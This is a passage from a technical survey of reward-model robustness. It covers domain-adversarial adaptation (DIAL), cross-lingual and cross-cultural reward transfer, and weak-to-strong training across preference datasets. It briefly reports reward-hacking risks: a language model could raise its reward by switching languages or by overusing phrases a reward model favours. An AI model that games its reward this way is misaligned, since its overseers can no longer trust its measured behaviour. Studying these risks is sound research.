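The theorem can fail even when the source and target domains share a true reward function. Suppose responses are single numbers. In the source pair, 0 and 1, people prefer 1, and in the target pair, 0.01 and 1.01, they prefer 0.01. One reward function can produce both preferences because all four responses are different. The reward model r(y) = 10y has a K of 10 and a source error of about 0.00005. The distance W₁ is 0.01, so the theorem bounds the target error at about 0.05, but the actual target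 error is 0.99995.

The mistake is in the proof, which replaces "rejected" and "preferred" with any two responses and so drops the information about which one people chose. A valid version would measure the distance between whole pairs, with the preferred response always listed first. In the example, that distance is 2, which makes the bound too loose to be informative. Measuring this distance requires target labels, so the repaired bound has the same practical limitation as the one with λ*.

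The theorem also doesn't match the method, because its W₁ is a distance between the texts, which training cannot change, whereas DIAL reduces the distance between their embeddings. *Barycentric-alignment and reconstruction loss minimization for domain generalization* (2021) derives a Wasserstein bound for representations, and that bound retains a term for combined risk. Zhao and colleagues' counterexample shows why such a term is necessary. These problems don't affect DIAL's measured accuracies, but the theorem gives no reason to expect similar gains elsewhere.

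### Finding the odd one out

Wu and Choudhury also tested whether DIAL avoids *spurious rewards*, rules that fit the source labels for the wrong reason. They made lists of five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the reward model had to give the odd one the highest score. A model trained on lists of mostly fruit can succeed by learning "not fruit". On lists of mostly vegetables, that rule scores all five items equally when the odd one is a sauce, and picks a vegetable when the odd one is a fruit. If the odd items come equally from the four other categories, the rule would be right about 15% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing.

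Over all 20 pairs of categories, source-only training averaged 31.8% and DIAL averaged 55.9%. DIAL did better on every pair, though its scores ranged from 39% to 76%. The mix of items in the lists may explain the improvement. Fruit makes up 80% of the candidate answers on lists of fruit but only about 5% on lists of vegetables, so a feature for "fruit" reveals the domain, and the domain loss discourages it. The loss doesn't discourage a feature for "belongs with most of the list", because that applies to 80% of candidates in both domains.

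Wu and Choudhury describe a case where this protection fails. The source lists contain fruit, with a vegetable as the odd item, and the target lists contain vegetables, with a fruit as the odd item. A reward model could align the two domains and still learn "not fruit", which is right for every source list and wrong for every target list.

The number of wrong answers per right answer determines whether the domain loss could detect this reversal. With four wrong answers, "not fruit" would apply to 20% of source candidates and 80% of target candidates, so the distance would be large. With one, it would apply to half the candidates in both domains, and the distance could be zero. Preference data normally pairs each preferred response with one rejected response. This removes the problem of unequal label proportions, but it also prevents the critic from detecting a complete reversal.

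They suggest using more diverse target data. Adding lists of sauces and desserts would help here, because "not fruit" could no longer have the same distribution in both domains. It is harder to know what kind of diversity would rule out an unknown shortcut in real preferences.

### Adapting during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the responses a reward model has to score, so Wu and Choudhury treated the original comparisons as the source and the language model's latest responses as the target. They trained a small Gemma model with PPO on 227 prompts from XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones such as "How do I kill a Python process?" After each of 20 rounds, the Gemma model wrote one response per prompt, and DIAL adapted the reward model to these responses. A larger language model judged whether each response complied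 or refused.

The language model improved faster with the adapted reward model than with a fixed one, and did better on held-out prompts. However, the adapted reward model also received extra training on the original comparisons. A control with the extra training but no critic would have shown how much the alignment contributed. Wu and Choudhury had to halve the learning rate every five rounds to keep DIAL stable, and they report that the same schedule did not help the fixed version.

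The problem of label proportions arises again in this use of DIAL. Half the responses in the original comparisons are preferred, but a language model that is learning to answer correctly will produce mostly good responses. Aligning its responses perfectly with the comparisons would therefore place many good responses among the bad ones. The experiment's success suggests that the alignment was far from perfect, perhaps because the domain loss had a weight of only 0.01.

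*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reweights the old comparisons instead of forcing the two sets of responses to look alike. If the current language model is three times as likely as the original to write the preferred response in a pair, and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 6 when the reward model is retrained. The method needs no new labels, and it is reasonable to treat the human labelling rule as fixed because only the responses have changed.

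In the main summarisation experiment, a larger reward model judged the summaries in place of people. The trained model's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time with repeated reweighting, 62.9% with ordinary PPO, and 57.1% with retraining on pseudo-labelled responses, though this last result varied widely between runs.

The weights may not account for most of the improvement. Whole responses can differ in probability by very large factors, so Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into about 1.007. They also changed PPO's penalty to keep the language model close to its most recent version instead of the original. In a separate single-run comparison, the penalty change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

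*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead gives the reward model the language model's current hidden states as additional input. Speech researchers had similarly given a recogniser a summary of the speaker's voice.

### Settings and checkpoints

It is unclear whether target labels influenced DIAL's results. Wu and Choudhury generally gave the domain loss the same weight but changed other settings from test to test. They added weight decay for the formal-to-original transfer and lowered the learning rate for the ten-example transfer, because each change made adversarial training more stable. Instability can be detected without target labels, so these changes do not prove that Wu and Choudhury used any.

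The choice of checkpoint is a bigger uncertainty. Wu and Choudhury evaluated their models every 1,000 steps and after each pass through the data, but they don't say whether they report the last checkpoint or the best one, or which labels they used to determine the best. DIAL's average accuracy gains were between 3 and 8 points, less than the difference oracle validation made in Musgrave and colleagues' image experiments. If the baselines also had oracle validation, part of its benefit would cancel out, but adversarial training tends to benefit more from a well-chosen stopping point.

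Each result averages three training runs, which usually differed by a point or two. The Reddit tests have 1,000 comparisons per forum, so any single accuracy also has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The average gains look real, but a difference of 2 or 3 points for one language on one forum could easily be noise.

Wu and Choudhury presented the work at a machine-learning conference workshop in 2025, and there seems to be no published replication or critique. All the reward models had about 2 billion parameters, and a larger multilingual model might have a smaller gap for DIAL to close.

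### Removing a named feature instead of the domain

Several later methods use similar penalties for a narrower purpose. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) groups responses by a variable that should not affect the reward, such as length, and penalises differences in the distribution of the model's outputs between groups. The adversarial model in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) deals with data in which the type of prompt is correlated with the objective annotators applied, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. It penalises features that let a second network predict the objective, and it generalised better when that correlation did not hold.

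*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the embedding into two parts and calculates the reward from only one of them. A gradient reversal layer, as in Ganin and colleagues' network, removes information about the reward from the other part. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) trains the language model itself to be invariant. It uses pairs of prompts that should receive equivalent answers, such as prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, and trains the model so that its responses to both prompts in a pair earn similar rewards. The paper warns that the reward model may not be invariant either. If it gives higher rewards to a warm tone for one group and to a plain list for another, the language model will learn to treat the groups differently.

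When developers specify what the reward should ignore, they supply some of the extra information that Johansson and colleagues showed to be necessary. A developer who knows that length is irrelevant can exclude the encoder that keeps brevity and discards accuracy, which DIAL's domain loss alone cannot do. But the developer can be wrong that length is irrelevant. Some people prefer longer answers because they want the detail, and penalizing length would then remove part of the preference the reward model is supposed to learn.

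## Reward models carried from English to other languages

A developer can try an English reward model in another language before adapting it with a method such as Wu and Choudhury's DIAL. The English model often works well if its base model learned many languages in pretraining, and this is the best evidence so far that learned preferences can transfer. But most of the evidence concerns preferences that people in different countries probably share, such as preferring accurate summaries to inaccurate ones.

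### Borrowed reward models for summaries and dialogue

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models in one language and used them to improve a language model's output in another. They had human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and human comparisons of dialogue responses in English, Spanish and Russian.

They used the reward models for best-of-N sampling, with 64 outputs per prompt, and for reinforcement learning with PPO. PPO helped little with dialogue. Judges compared the results with the language model's ordinary output, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. Two large language models judged the outputs in every language, and people also judged those in English and Spanish.

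The table gives the human judges' win rates in percent, after PPO for summaries and with best-of-64 for dialogue.

| Language of the reward model | English summaries | Spanish summaries | English dialogue | Spanish dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.4 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 52.0 |
| Spanish | 58.7 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 56.4 |
| German | 64.4 | 64.2 | – | – |
| Russian | 61.9 | 60.6 | – | – |
| Turkish | 63.3 | 64.9 | – | – |
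| Vietnamese | 66.2 | 64.7 | – | – |

For both English and Spanish summaries, four of the five reward models trained in other languages did better than the one trained in the same language as the summaries. None of these differences is reliable on its own, because the margin of error is about 6 points for summaries (250 comparisons each) and 9 or 10 for dialogue (100 each).

The overall pattern is more convincing. When PaLM-2-L, a large Google model, judged best-of-64 summaries, the English reward model beat the target language's own in all five other languages. In Turkish, for example, the English model's win rate was 67.2% and the Turkish model's was 60.4%. English had the advantage of more training ratings, with 14,031 compared to at most 8,741 for any other language. A few other transfers made summaries slightly worse, such as Vietnamese to German, which had a win rate of 46.5%.

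### Why another language can do better

Wu and colleagues suspect that using a reward model trained in a different language from the language model's protects against overfitting. If the summaries that Spanish raters liked happened to contain a certain phrase, a Spanish reward model may learn to reward that phrase, and a Spanish language model trained on its scores will then overuse it. An English reward model was not trained on ratings of that phrase, so it gives the language model less to exploit.

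Their evidence for this is weak. The words in a summary alone explained 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores when it scored its own language and 63% when it scored another. They also trained reward models on machine translations of the ratings data, which should make the target-language phrases exploitable again. These models had an average win rate of 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for borrowed reward models, but translation errors could also explain the difference.

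The English reward model predicted held-out ratings in the five other languages less accurately than each language's own reward model did (66.7% against 70.7% on average). The 4-point gap may reflect quirks of the data, or something that those raters cared about and English raters did not. Label shift may also contribute, because raters judged summaries one at a time, and the share of the more common rating ranged from 53% in German to 68% in Vietnamese. The human judgements of the resulting summaries don't settle which explanation is right. When people judged Spanish summaries, the English reward model had a slightly higher win rate than the Spanish one after PPO, but a slightly lower one with best-of-N sampling (67.4% against 69.0%). Only language models judged the results for the other four languages.

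In dialogue, the transfer may partly reflect a preference about length. A rule based only on which response was longer got 66% to 71% of comparisons right, depending on the language, while the English reward model got 68% to 76%.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) also found English to be a good source in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, trained reward models on each version, and tested them on translations of RewardBench. With both base models they tried, the English reward model averaged 2.6 to 6.0 points higher in every language than the one trained in that language. The gains were largest on reasoning, at up to 26.7 points in Chinese. The exception was ordinary chat in Chinese, where it scored 14.0 points lower with one base model and 11.1 lower with the other.

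Hong and colleagues argue that English reward models do better because training in English disturbs the base model's internal features the least. But every non-English reward model they compared was trained on machine translations, and translation errors probably made these models less accurate. The result is a reason not to translate English preference data for training, but it is only weak evidence about the value of collecting new comparisons from Korean or Chinese speakers.

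### Less toxic text in 17 languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found that a narrower preference, for non-toxic text, transferred broadly. They used direct preference optimization to train models on 24,576 English pairs of a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, then tested them in 17 languages with prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt, and an automatic classifier checked whether any of them was toxic.

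For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For five other models, it fell by 34 to 44 percentage points, to between 6% and 23%. The largest models improved less, probably because the researchers retrained less than 2% of those models' parameters. The models' text also became somewhat less fluent.

To find out why English training worked in other languages, Li and colleagues looked at mGPT's neurons. Each neuron responds to certain patterns in the text and, when active, makes certain words more likely. Using a toxicity detector trained on English comments, they identified 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic words and were active when English prompts led to toxic text. Some of these neurons promoted words for the same offensive idea in several languages, and toxic prompts in many languages activated them.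 Suppressing the 36 neurons by hand cut average toxicity over the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1. Preference tuning in English had also made them less active, so it changed a part of the model that the languages share.

If this explanation is right, transfer should be weaker for languages that the model represents less like English. The results fit this, with toxicity falling least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Toxicity tended to fall more in languages where mGPT's features were better at matching sentences to their English translations (a correlation of 0.73). A developer could measure this matching before training, using only translated sentences and no preference labels.

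Other safety training has transferred less well. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training a model to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly, even to Chinese. They also did not measure how much their own method reduced culture-specific toxicity, which English examples would be least likely to cover.

### How much accuracy falls outside English

*M-RewardBench*, by Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), uses Google Translate to translate RewardBench's comparisons into more than 20 languages. People then checked the translations and removed the worst. The paper evaluates trained reward models, models tuned with direct preference optimization, and general language models prompted to act as judges. The table shows one judge, two trained reward models and one preference-tuned model. The last two columns give the change from English in percentage points.

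| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Best language | Worst language | Change on chat | Change on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 83.5 | French, 85.2 | Persian, 81.9 | −1.6 | +0.8 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | Spanish, 79.8 | Hebrew, 64.0 | −20.8 | −6.6 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 70.5 | Portuguese, 75.5 | Greek, 60.5 | −10.3 | −4.7 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | 68.1 | German, 73.6 | Persian, 57.5 | −20.4 | +1.0 |

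Gureja and colleagues found that language models prompted to act as judges lost 3% in accuracy on average outside English, while classifier and implicit reward models lost more than 8%. Among the ten best models, the average loss was about 6 points on chat, difficult chat and safety, but only 2 on reasoning, where the correctness of an answer doesn't depend on the language. Better translations led to higher scores, so poor translation caused some of the loss.

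These models are now old, and *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer ones, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, outperform the original baselines. The choice of languages also makes the models look better than they are. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which builds a similar benchmark for models that handle images, describes none of the original languages as low-resource and adds Bengali and Kazakh.

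High accuracy on pairs can also hide differences in how reward models score the same content across languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck et al., 2026) compared the scores that four reward models and four judges gave the same content in 23 languages. The reward models gave the highest scores in languages such as Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew, and the lowest in English. Across languages, scores had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the amount of text on the web. One answer to a question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

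Bradley–Terry training doesn't prevent scores from shifting between languages, since it doesn't set a common level for scores across prompts. The shift doesn't affect the choice between two Ukrainian answers, but it matters if a developer accepts every response above a fixed score. With the cut-off at the median score, acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages, even though accuracy in ranking pairs of responses was often above 90%. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a language model in training could raise its reward by switching languages.

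### Reading a language and sharing its speakers' preferences

When a benchmark is translated into Korean, each pair keeps the label of its English original, as in DIAL's translated tests. A low score could therefore mean that the reward model processes Korean poorly, but it can't show that Koreans have different preferences. A reward model that processed Korean perfectly but had learned only American preferences could get a perfect score, while one that had correctly learned where Koreans disagree with Americans would be marked wrong on those pairs.

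*JuICE* (2026) separates language errors from cultural errors by having annotators mark both in responses written for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Responses in the local language had many more language errors. English responses for the same countries avoided some of these errors but still got local details wrong. Language models acting as judges mostly caught explicit errors, while people also noticed implied ones, such as the wrong tone.

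*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test of cultural awareness in ten languages. For each question, a reward model has to pick the one suitable answer out of four. The best model averaged 76.5%, with 83.4% in German, 71.5% in English and 69.9% in Arabic. Questions about values were the hardest and questions about safety the easiest.

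They then trained a language model with each of 17 reward models and tested it on cultural tasks. Scores on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while scores on CARB explained more than 60%. A reward model's ability to read a language therefore seems to be a poor guide to its cultural fit. But language models wrote CARB's answers, using notes on the right culture for the suitable answers and notes on another culture for the unsuitable ones, and annotators checked only a sample. CARB therefore tests whether a reward model can recognise which culture an answer fits, which is not quite the same as recognising what people in that culture prefer.

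Reward models can learn cultural fit from suitable data. In *CRISP* (2026), reward models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters were trained on comparisons based on cultural norms. They chose better answers on two cultural benchmarks than much larger general reward models did.

### Preferences collected in several countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. It uses PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked to language models, often about controversial subjects, and rated the responses. The table shows how often a general reward model agreed with raters in each country, before and after further training on comparisons from other raters in the same country.

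| Country | General reward model (%) | After training on that country (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 |
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Average | 58.6 | 62.1 |

Language can't explain much of this, because 99% of PRISM is in English. But the average gain of 3.6 points doesn't reflect national differences alone, because the extra training also taught the reward model about PRISM's subjects, response styles and rating method. Training on Canadian comparisons and testing on Mexican ones would have shown how much of the gain was specific to a country. The low scores after training suggest that much of the disagreement is between individuals.

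*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They were shown everyday chatbot prompts, each with several answers, including ones written to express opposite values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone who is grieving. In all five countries, preferences centred roughly on the balanced answers, though many people preferred answers on each side. A person's country or language may therefore be a fairly weak guide to which answer they want.

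They also found a reason ordinary preference data may hide such differences. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of four sampled answers expressed traditional values, or none put security first. Annotators can't show a preference for an answer they never see, so people in two countries could label such a dataset identically even if they want different things.

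People from the same culture may also disagree about what is appropriate in it. *CARE* (2025) collected cultural preferences from native Chinese, Arabic and Japanese speakers and found high agreement. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), however, native Arabic speakers rated responses for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5, and each of the 50 most disputed responses received both a 1 and a 5. These responses were selected because raters disagreed about them most, but the raters usually gave coherent reasons based on different criteria.

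Other studies compare reward scores with opinion surveys. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) converted seven reward models' scores for survey answers into probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. The reward models largely agreed on which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. How closely they matched overall depended more on the reward model than on the group. This closeness is hard to interpret, because a reward model that scores all answers about equally will look fairly close to any divided population.

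A language model does not always pick up the biases of the reward model used to train it. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) reported in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that the Starling reward model rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States. The language model trained with it did not seem to share this bias. But in all the models they tested, preference tuning moved answers to survey questions closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria.

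Tuning for values can also produce answers that people like better. In blind comparisons, *PLURAL* (2026) found that people preferred a model tuned on its global values data to the untuned version with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil. The result for Brazil was not statistically significant. The comparisons don't show whether people in Japan would have disliked the answers that people in India preferred.

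### What would count as concept shift

Concept shift between countries would mean that people who understand the same pair of responses equally well label it differently depending on where they live. Some disagreement would occur within any one country, so a measurement has to subtract it. Let p be the share of people in one country who prefer response A, and q the share in another. Two people from different countries disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two people from the same country disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) in the first and 2q(1 − q) in the second. Subtracting the average of these two from the disagreement between countries leaves

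(p − q)²

If 70% of people in one country and 40% in another prefer the first of two responses, two people picked at random from different countries disagree 54% of the time. Two people from the same country disagree 45% of the time on average, so only 9 points come from the difference between the countries.

Whether excess disagreement between two countries harms a shared reward model depends on whether their majorities agree. If 70% of people in one country prefer A to B but only 40% do in the other, either ranking is wrong for most people in one of the countries. If the shares are 90% and 60%, the excess disagreement is still 9 points, but ranking A first suits the majority in both.

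No published study seems to report how often national majorities differ on identical pairs. PRISM can't provide the figure because each prompt has only one annotator. *CuBEs* (2026) recruited at least five annotators from each of 12 cultures, but gave each culture its own set of tasks. The survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues comes closest to the right design. It used professional translations of the same answers and, if the samples were of equal size, had about 1,000 people per prompt in each country. Its 60 prompts could show whether majorities ever reverse, but not how often they do in ordinary use, because most of the answers were generated by language models and selected to bring out differences in values.

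## Reward models moved between preference datasets

A reward model can lose accuracy when it is tested on comparisons that another team collected for the same stated purpose, even if the language and country stay the same. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. On average, a reward model tested on a dataset it was not trained on scored 5.2 percentage points lower than a model trained on that dataset. The loss was much larger for helpfulness than for harmlessness, and it is hard to say how much of it comes from annotators who wanted different things.

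### Six datasets with two purposes

The table combines Le and colleagues' description of the datasets with their measurements of length. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response is longer.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Preferred response (average tokens) | Preferred is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | People choosing between two responses | 56 | 59% |
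| HelpSteer3 | Graded preferences from several people per pair | 389 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's ratings on several criteria | 275 | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | People choosing the less harmful response | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Choice of the safer response | 82 | 38% |
| RAIL | Several criteria for responsible AI | 47 | 34% |

The prompts also differ. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that those in HelpSteer3 cover general subjects, science, code and several languages. They average 565 tokens, compared with 162 in Anthropic Helpful. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes how Anthropic's crowdworkers deliberately elicited harmful responses from a language model for the harmlessness comparisons.

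The next two tables show the accuracy, in percent, of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters after training on each dataset's own labels.

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6 | 67.8 | 71.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0 | 79.3 | 73.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7 | 71.3 | 77.3 |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
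|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 | 92.6 | 90.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 | 89.3 | 81.2 |
| RAIL | 70.2 | 96.5 | 91.1 |

A Qwen model of the same size gave similar results. Across both models, the average drop was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. Moving between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful lowered scores by 12 to 14 points in either direction. But both models did better on PKU-SafeRLHF after training on either of the other harmlessness datasets than after training on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) made a similar comparison with Anthropic's data, UltraFeedback and Skywork, and found that training on comparisons from the test dataset worked best in most cases.

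### A weak teacher and a strong student

Le and colleagues were mainly interested in *weak-to-strong* training, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's labels. The small model stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. For each dataset, they trained a small teacher on half the comparisons, had it label the other half, and trained a large student on those labels. This is pseudo-labelling, but applied to source data. The teachers were a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion, and the students had 8 billion.

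Three measures compare the student with its teacher:

source gain = student's source accuracy − teacher's source accuracy

target gain = student's target accuracy − teacher's target accuracy

net transfer score = target gain − any loss on the source

The next table applies them to Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The first two columns show accuracy in percent. The last row shows a large model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels.

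| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | Source gain | Target gain | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75.74 | 59.43 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary student | 72.68 | 59.39 | −3.06 | −0.04 | −3.10 |
| SEAM student | 64.15 | 67.63 | −11.59 | 8.20 | −3.39 |
| Anchored student | 76.07 | 56.82 | 0.33 | −2.61 | −2.61 |
| Trained on original labels | 79.23 | 58.40 | 3.49 | −1.03 | −1.03 |

The ordinary student did as well as its teacher on the target dataset, Anthropic Helpful, but 3.06 points worse on the source dataset, HelpSteer3, so its net score is −3.10. The anchored student, which used Le and colleagues' remedy, did slightly better than its teacher on HelpSteer3, by 0.33 points or three of the 915 test comparisons. It did clearly worse on Anthropic Helpful, losing about 61 of 2,332 comparisons relative to its teacher.

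The teacher's mistakes can't be the main cause of that loss, because the large model trained on the original labels also did worse than the teacher on Anthropic Helpful. Results from SEAM, an earlier method, suggest that something in HelpSteer3's labels led the model to misjudge Anthropic's comparisons. In SEAM, the large model writes out reasons based on general principles, and the small model uses them to choose a label. SEAM's Qwen students scored about 68% on Anthropic Helpful whichever of the three helpfulness datasets they trained on, so they seem to have relied mostly on what the large model already knew. Training on HelpSteer3's own labels gave a score 9 points lower.

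### Keeping the pretrained features

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset replaces broadly useful features from pretraining with features specific to that dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the student as it was before training and penalises departures from it:

L = L_preference + β D

The first term is the usual loss on the teacher's labels. D is the average squared difference between the student's last-layer features and the frozen copy's, taken over the tokens of both responses. Speech researchers had similarly penalised recognisers for moving far from their original parameters. Le and colleagues chose a β of 0.0001 by accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 comparisons and kept it for every other dataset and model, so the choice used no target labels.

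ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. These comparisons overlap, because the net transfer score equals the target gain whenever the student has lost nothing on the source. Average accuracy shows a smaller benefit. Ordinary students scored 6.4 points below a target-trained model, and students trained with ANCHOR scored 5.5 points below. Of the 6.4 points, 5.2 are lost even with the original labels, and the other 1.2 come from using a weak teacher. ANCHOR recovered 0.9 of those 1.2 points.

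The benefit did carry over to selecting responses. For Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, anchoring raised the rate at which they picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses from 45.2% to 48.9%. An ordinary student trained on UltraFeedback reached 53.6%.

On the difficult transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, anchoring raised the Llama student's accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2% but lowered the Qwen student's from 59.4% to 56.8%. Neither a stronger penalty nor one on the middle layers prevented the Qwen student's decline. The target gains, 8.2 points for Llama and −2.6 for Qwen, exaggerate the difference between the two results because the Llama teacher scored only 53.0% on Anthropic Helpful, which left its student much more room to improve.

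### Why percentage recovery is unstable

Earlier weak-to-strong studies usually reported the *performance gap recovered*, the share of the distance between the teacher and a strong model trained on true labels that the student covers:

(student − teacher) / (strong model − teacher)

This works when the teacher is much worse than the strong model. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen teacher scored 87.97% and the strong model 88.05%, a difference of about one test comparison. The anchored student scored 90.18%, which is 2.21 points above the teacher, so it "recovered" about 2,760% of the 0.08-point gap. If the strong model had got one more comparison right, that percentage would have roughly halved.

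The recovery percentage can also mislead when both differences are negative. In the transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, the anchored Qwen student scored 2.61 below the teacher and the strong model scored 1.03 below it. Dividing −2.61 by −1.03 gives a recovery of 253%, which would make a failure look like a success. Le and colleagues reported the percentage only for tests on the source, to allow comparison with earlier studies, and they warn that it can take extreme values when the gap is small.

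The percentage of the gap recovered is more informative in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), at least for preferences, where the gap was about 7 points. The researchers trained teacher models on helpfulness comparisons, used them to label harmlessness comparisons, and tuned a larger language model on those labels. The larger model recovered 22% of the gap with one teacher and 59% with three, when training also learned how much weight to give each. In a related test on images, the student model did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption.

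### Conflicting rules or unfamiliar inputs

The datasets differ in prompts, responses, annotators and criteria all at once. Le and colleagues call this a compound shift and do not try to estimate how much of the loss each difference causes. The criteria could matter as much as treebank guidelines did in parsing, but the accuracies put some limits on their effect.

A reward model trained on RAIL ranked 96.5% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs correctly, so the two datasets' labeling criteria can't conflict on more than a few percent of those pairs. The model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF ranked only 81.2% of RAIL pairs correctly. The more likely reason is that PKU-SafeRLHF's comparisons don't cover everything that matters in RAIL, which is a difference in inputs rather than in labeling criteria.

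Conflicting rules could explain more of the gap for helpfulness. The Qwen model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels scored 13.9 points below a HelpSteer3-trained model on HelpSteer3. An anchored student that had also never seen HelpSteer3 scored only 8.6 points below, and it did slightly better on Anthropic Helpful too. About 5 of the 13.9 points were avoidable without adopting a different rule. The other 8.6 could reflect conflicting rules or HelpSteer3's long prompts about code and science. This estimate comes from one model family, since anchoring did not help the Llama student on the same transfer.

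Comparing labels on shared pairs would be more direct, but the datasets hardly overlap. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) looked for pairs with opposite labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and found none. It describes the conflict as more a difference in distribution than a disagreement between labels. But the two sets share only 0.86% of their prompts, so opposite labels were unlikely to appear even if the annotators' rules were incompatible.

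*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on the same UltraFeedback pairs. A single judge model relabelled the test pairs, so their labels all followed one rule. How well the training comparisons covered the test comparisons helped explain which models did well. This supports the view that inputs matter, although the four training sets followed different labelling rules.

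Other researchers have compared preference datasets and found conflicts in what they reward. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) extracted interpretable features from preference data without specifying them in advance. They found that Reddit users preferred jokes and informality, while annotators of Anthropic's data and of PRISM, the international dataset, preferred responses without them. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also found that two other datasets favoured polite and less harmful responses but Arena votes did not. The three datasets agreed fairly well on most other traits.

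Some apparent conflicts depend on the subject of the prompt. In Arena votes between Llama 3 and two rivals, *VibeCheck* (2024) found that formality, humour and emotional language helped a response in writing tasks and hurt it in science and coding. A reward model can learn both rules, because the prompt reveals the subject, but only if its training data cover both. Datasets also differ in the subjects they cover. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) classified users' claims in three datasets. Most claims in Anthropic's data were factual, while Community Alignment, a more recent dataset, had more claims about morality, relationships and the users themselves. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* adds that a user's aims influence both what they ask and which answer they choose, so the inputs and the labelling rule tend to change together.

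No published study seems to have had two groups of annotators label the same pairs, with each group following a different dataset's instructions. Movva and colleagues came closest by relabelling the harmful examples in the Arena data. This raised safety by 37% without lowering general performance, so the labelling rule for those pairs mattered. The result does not show how often Arena's voters and Anthropic's crowdworkers would disagree.

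### Inconsistent labels

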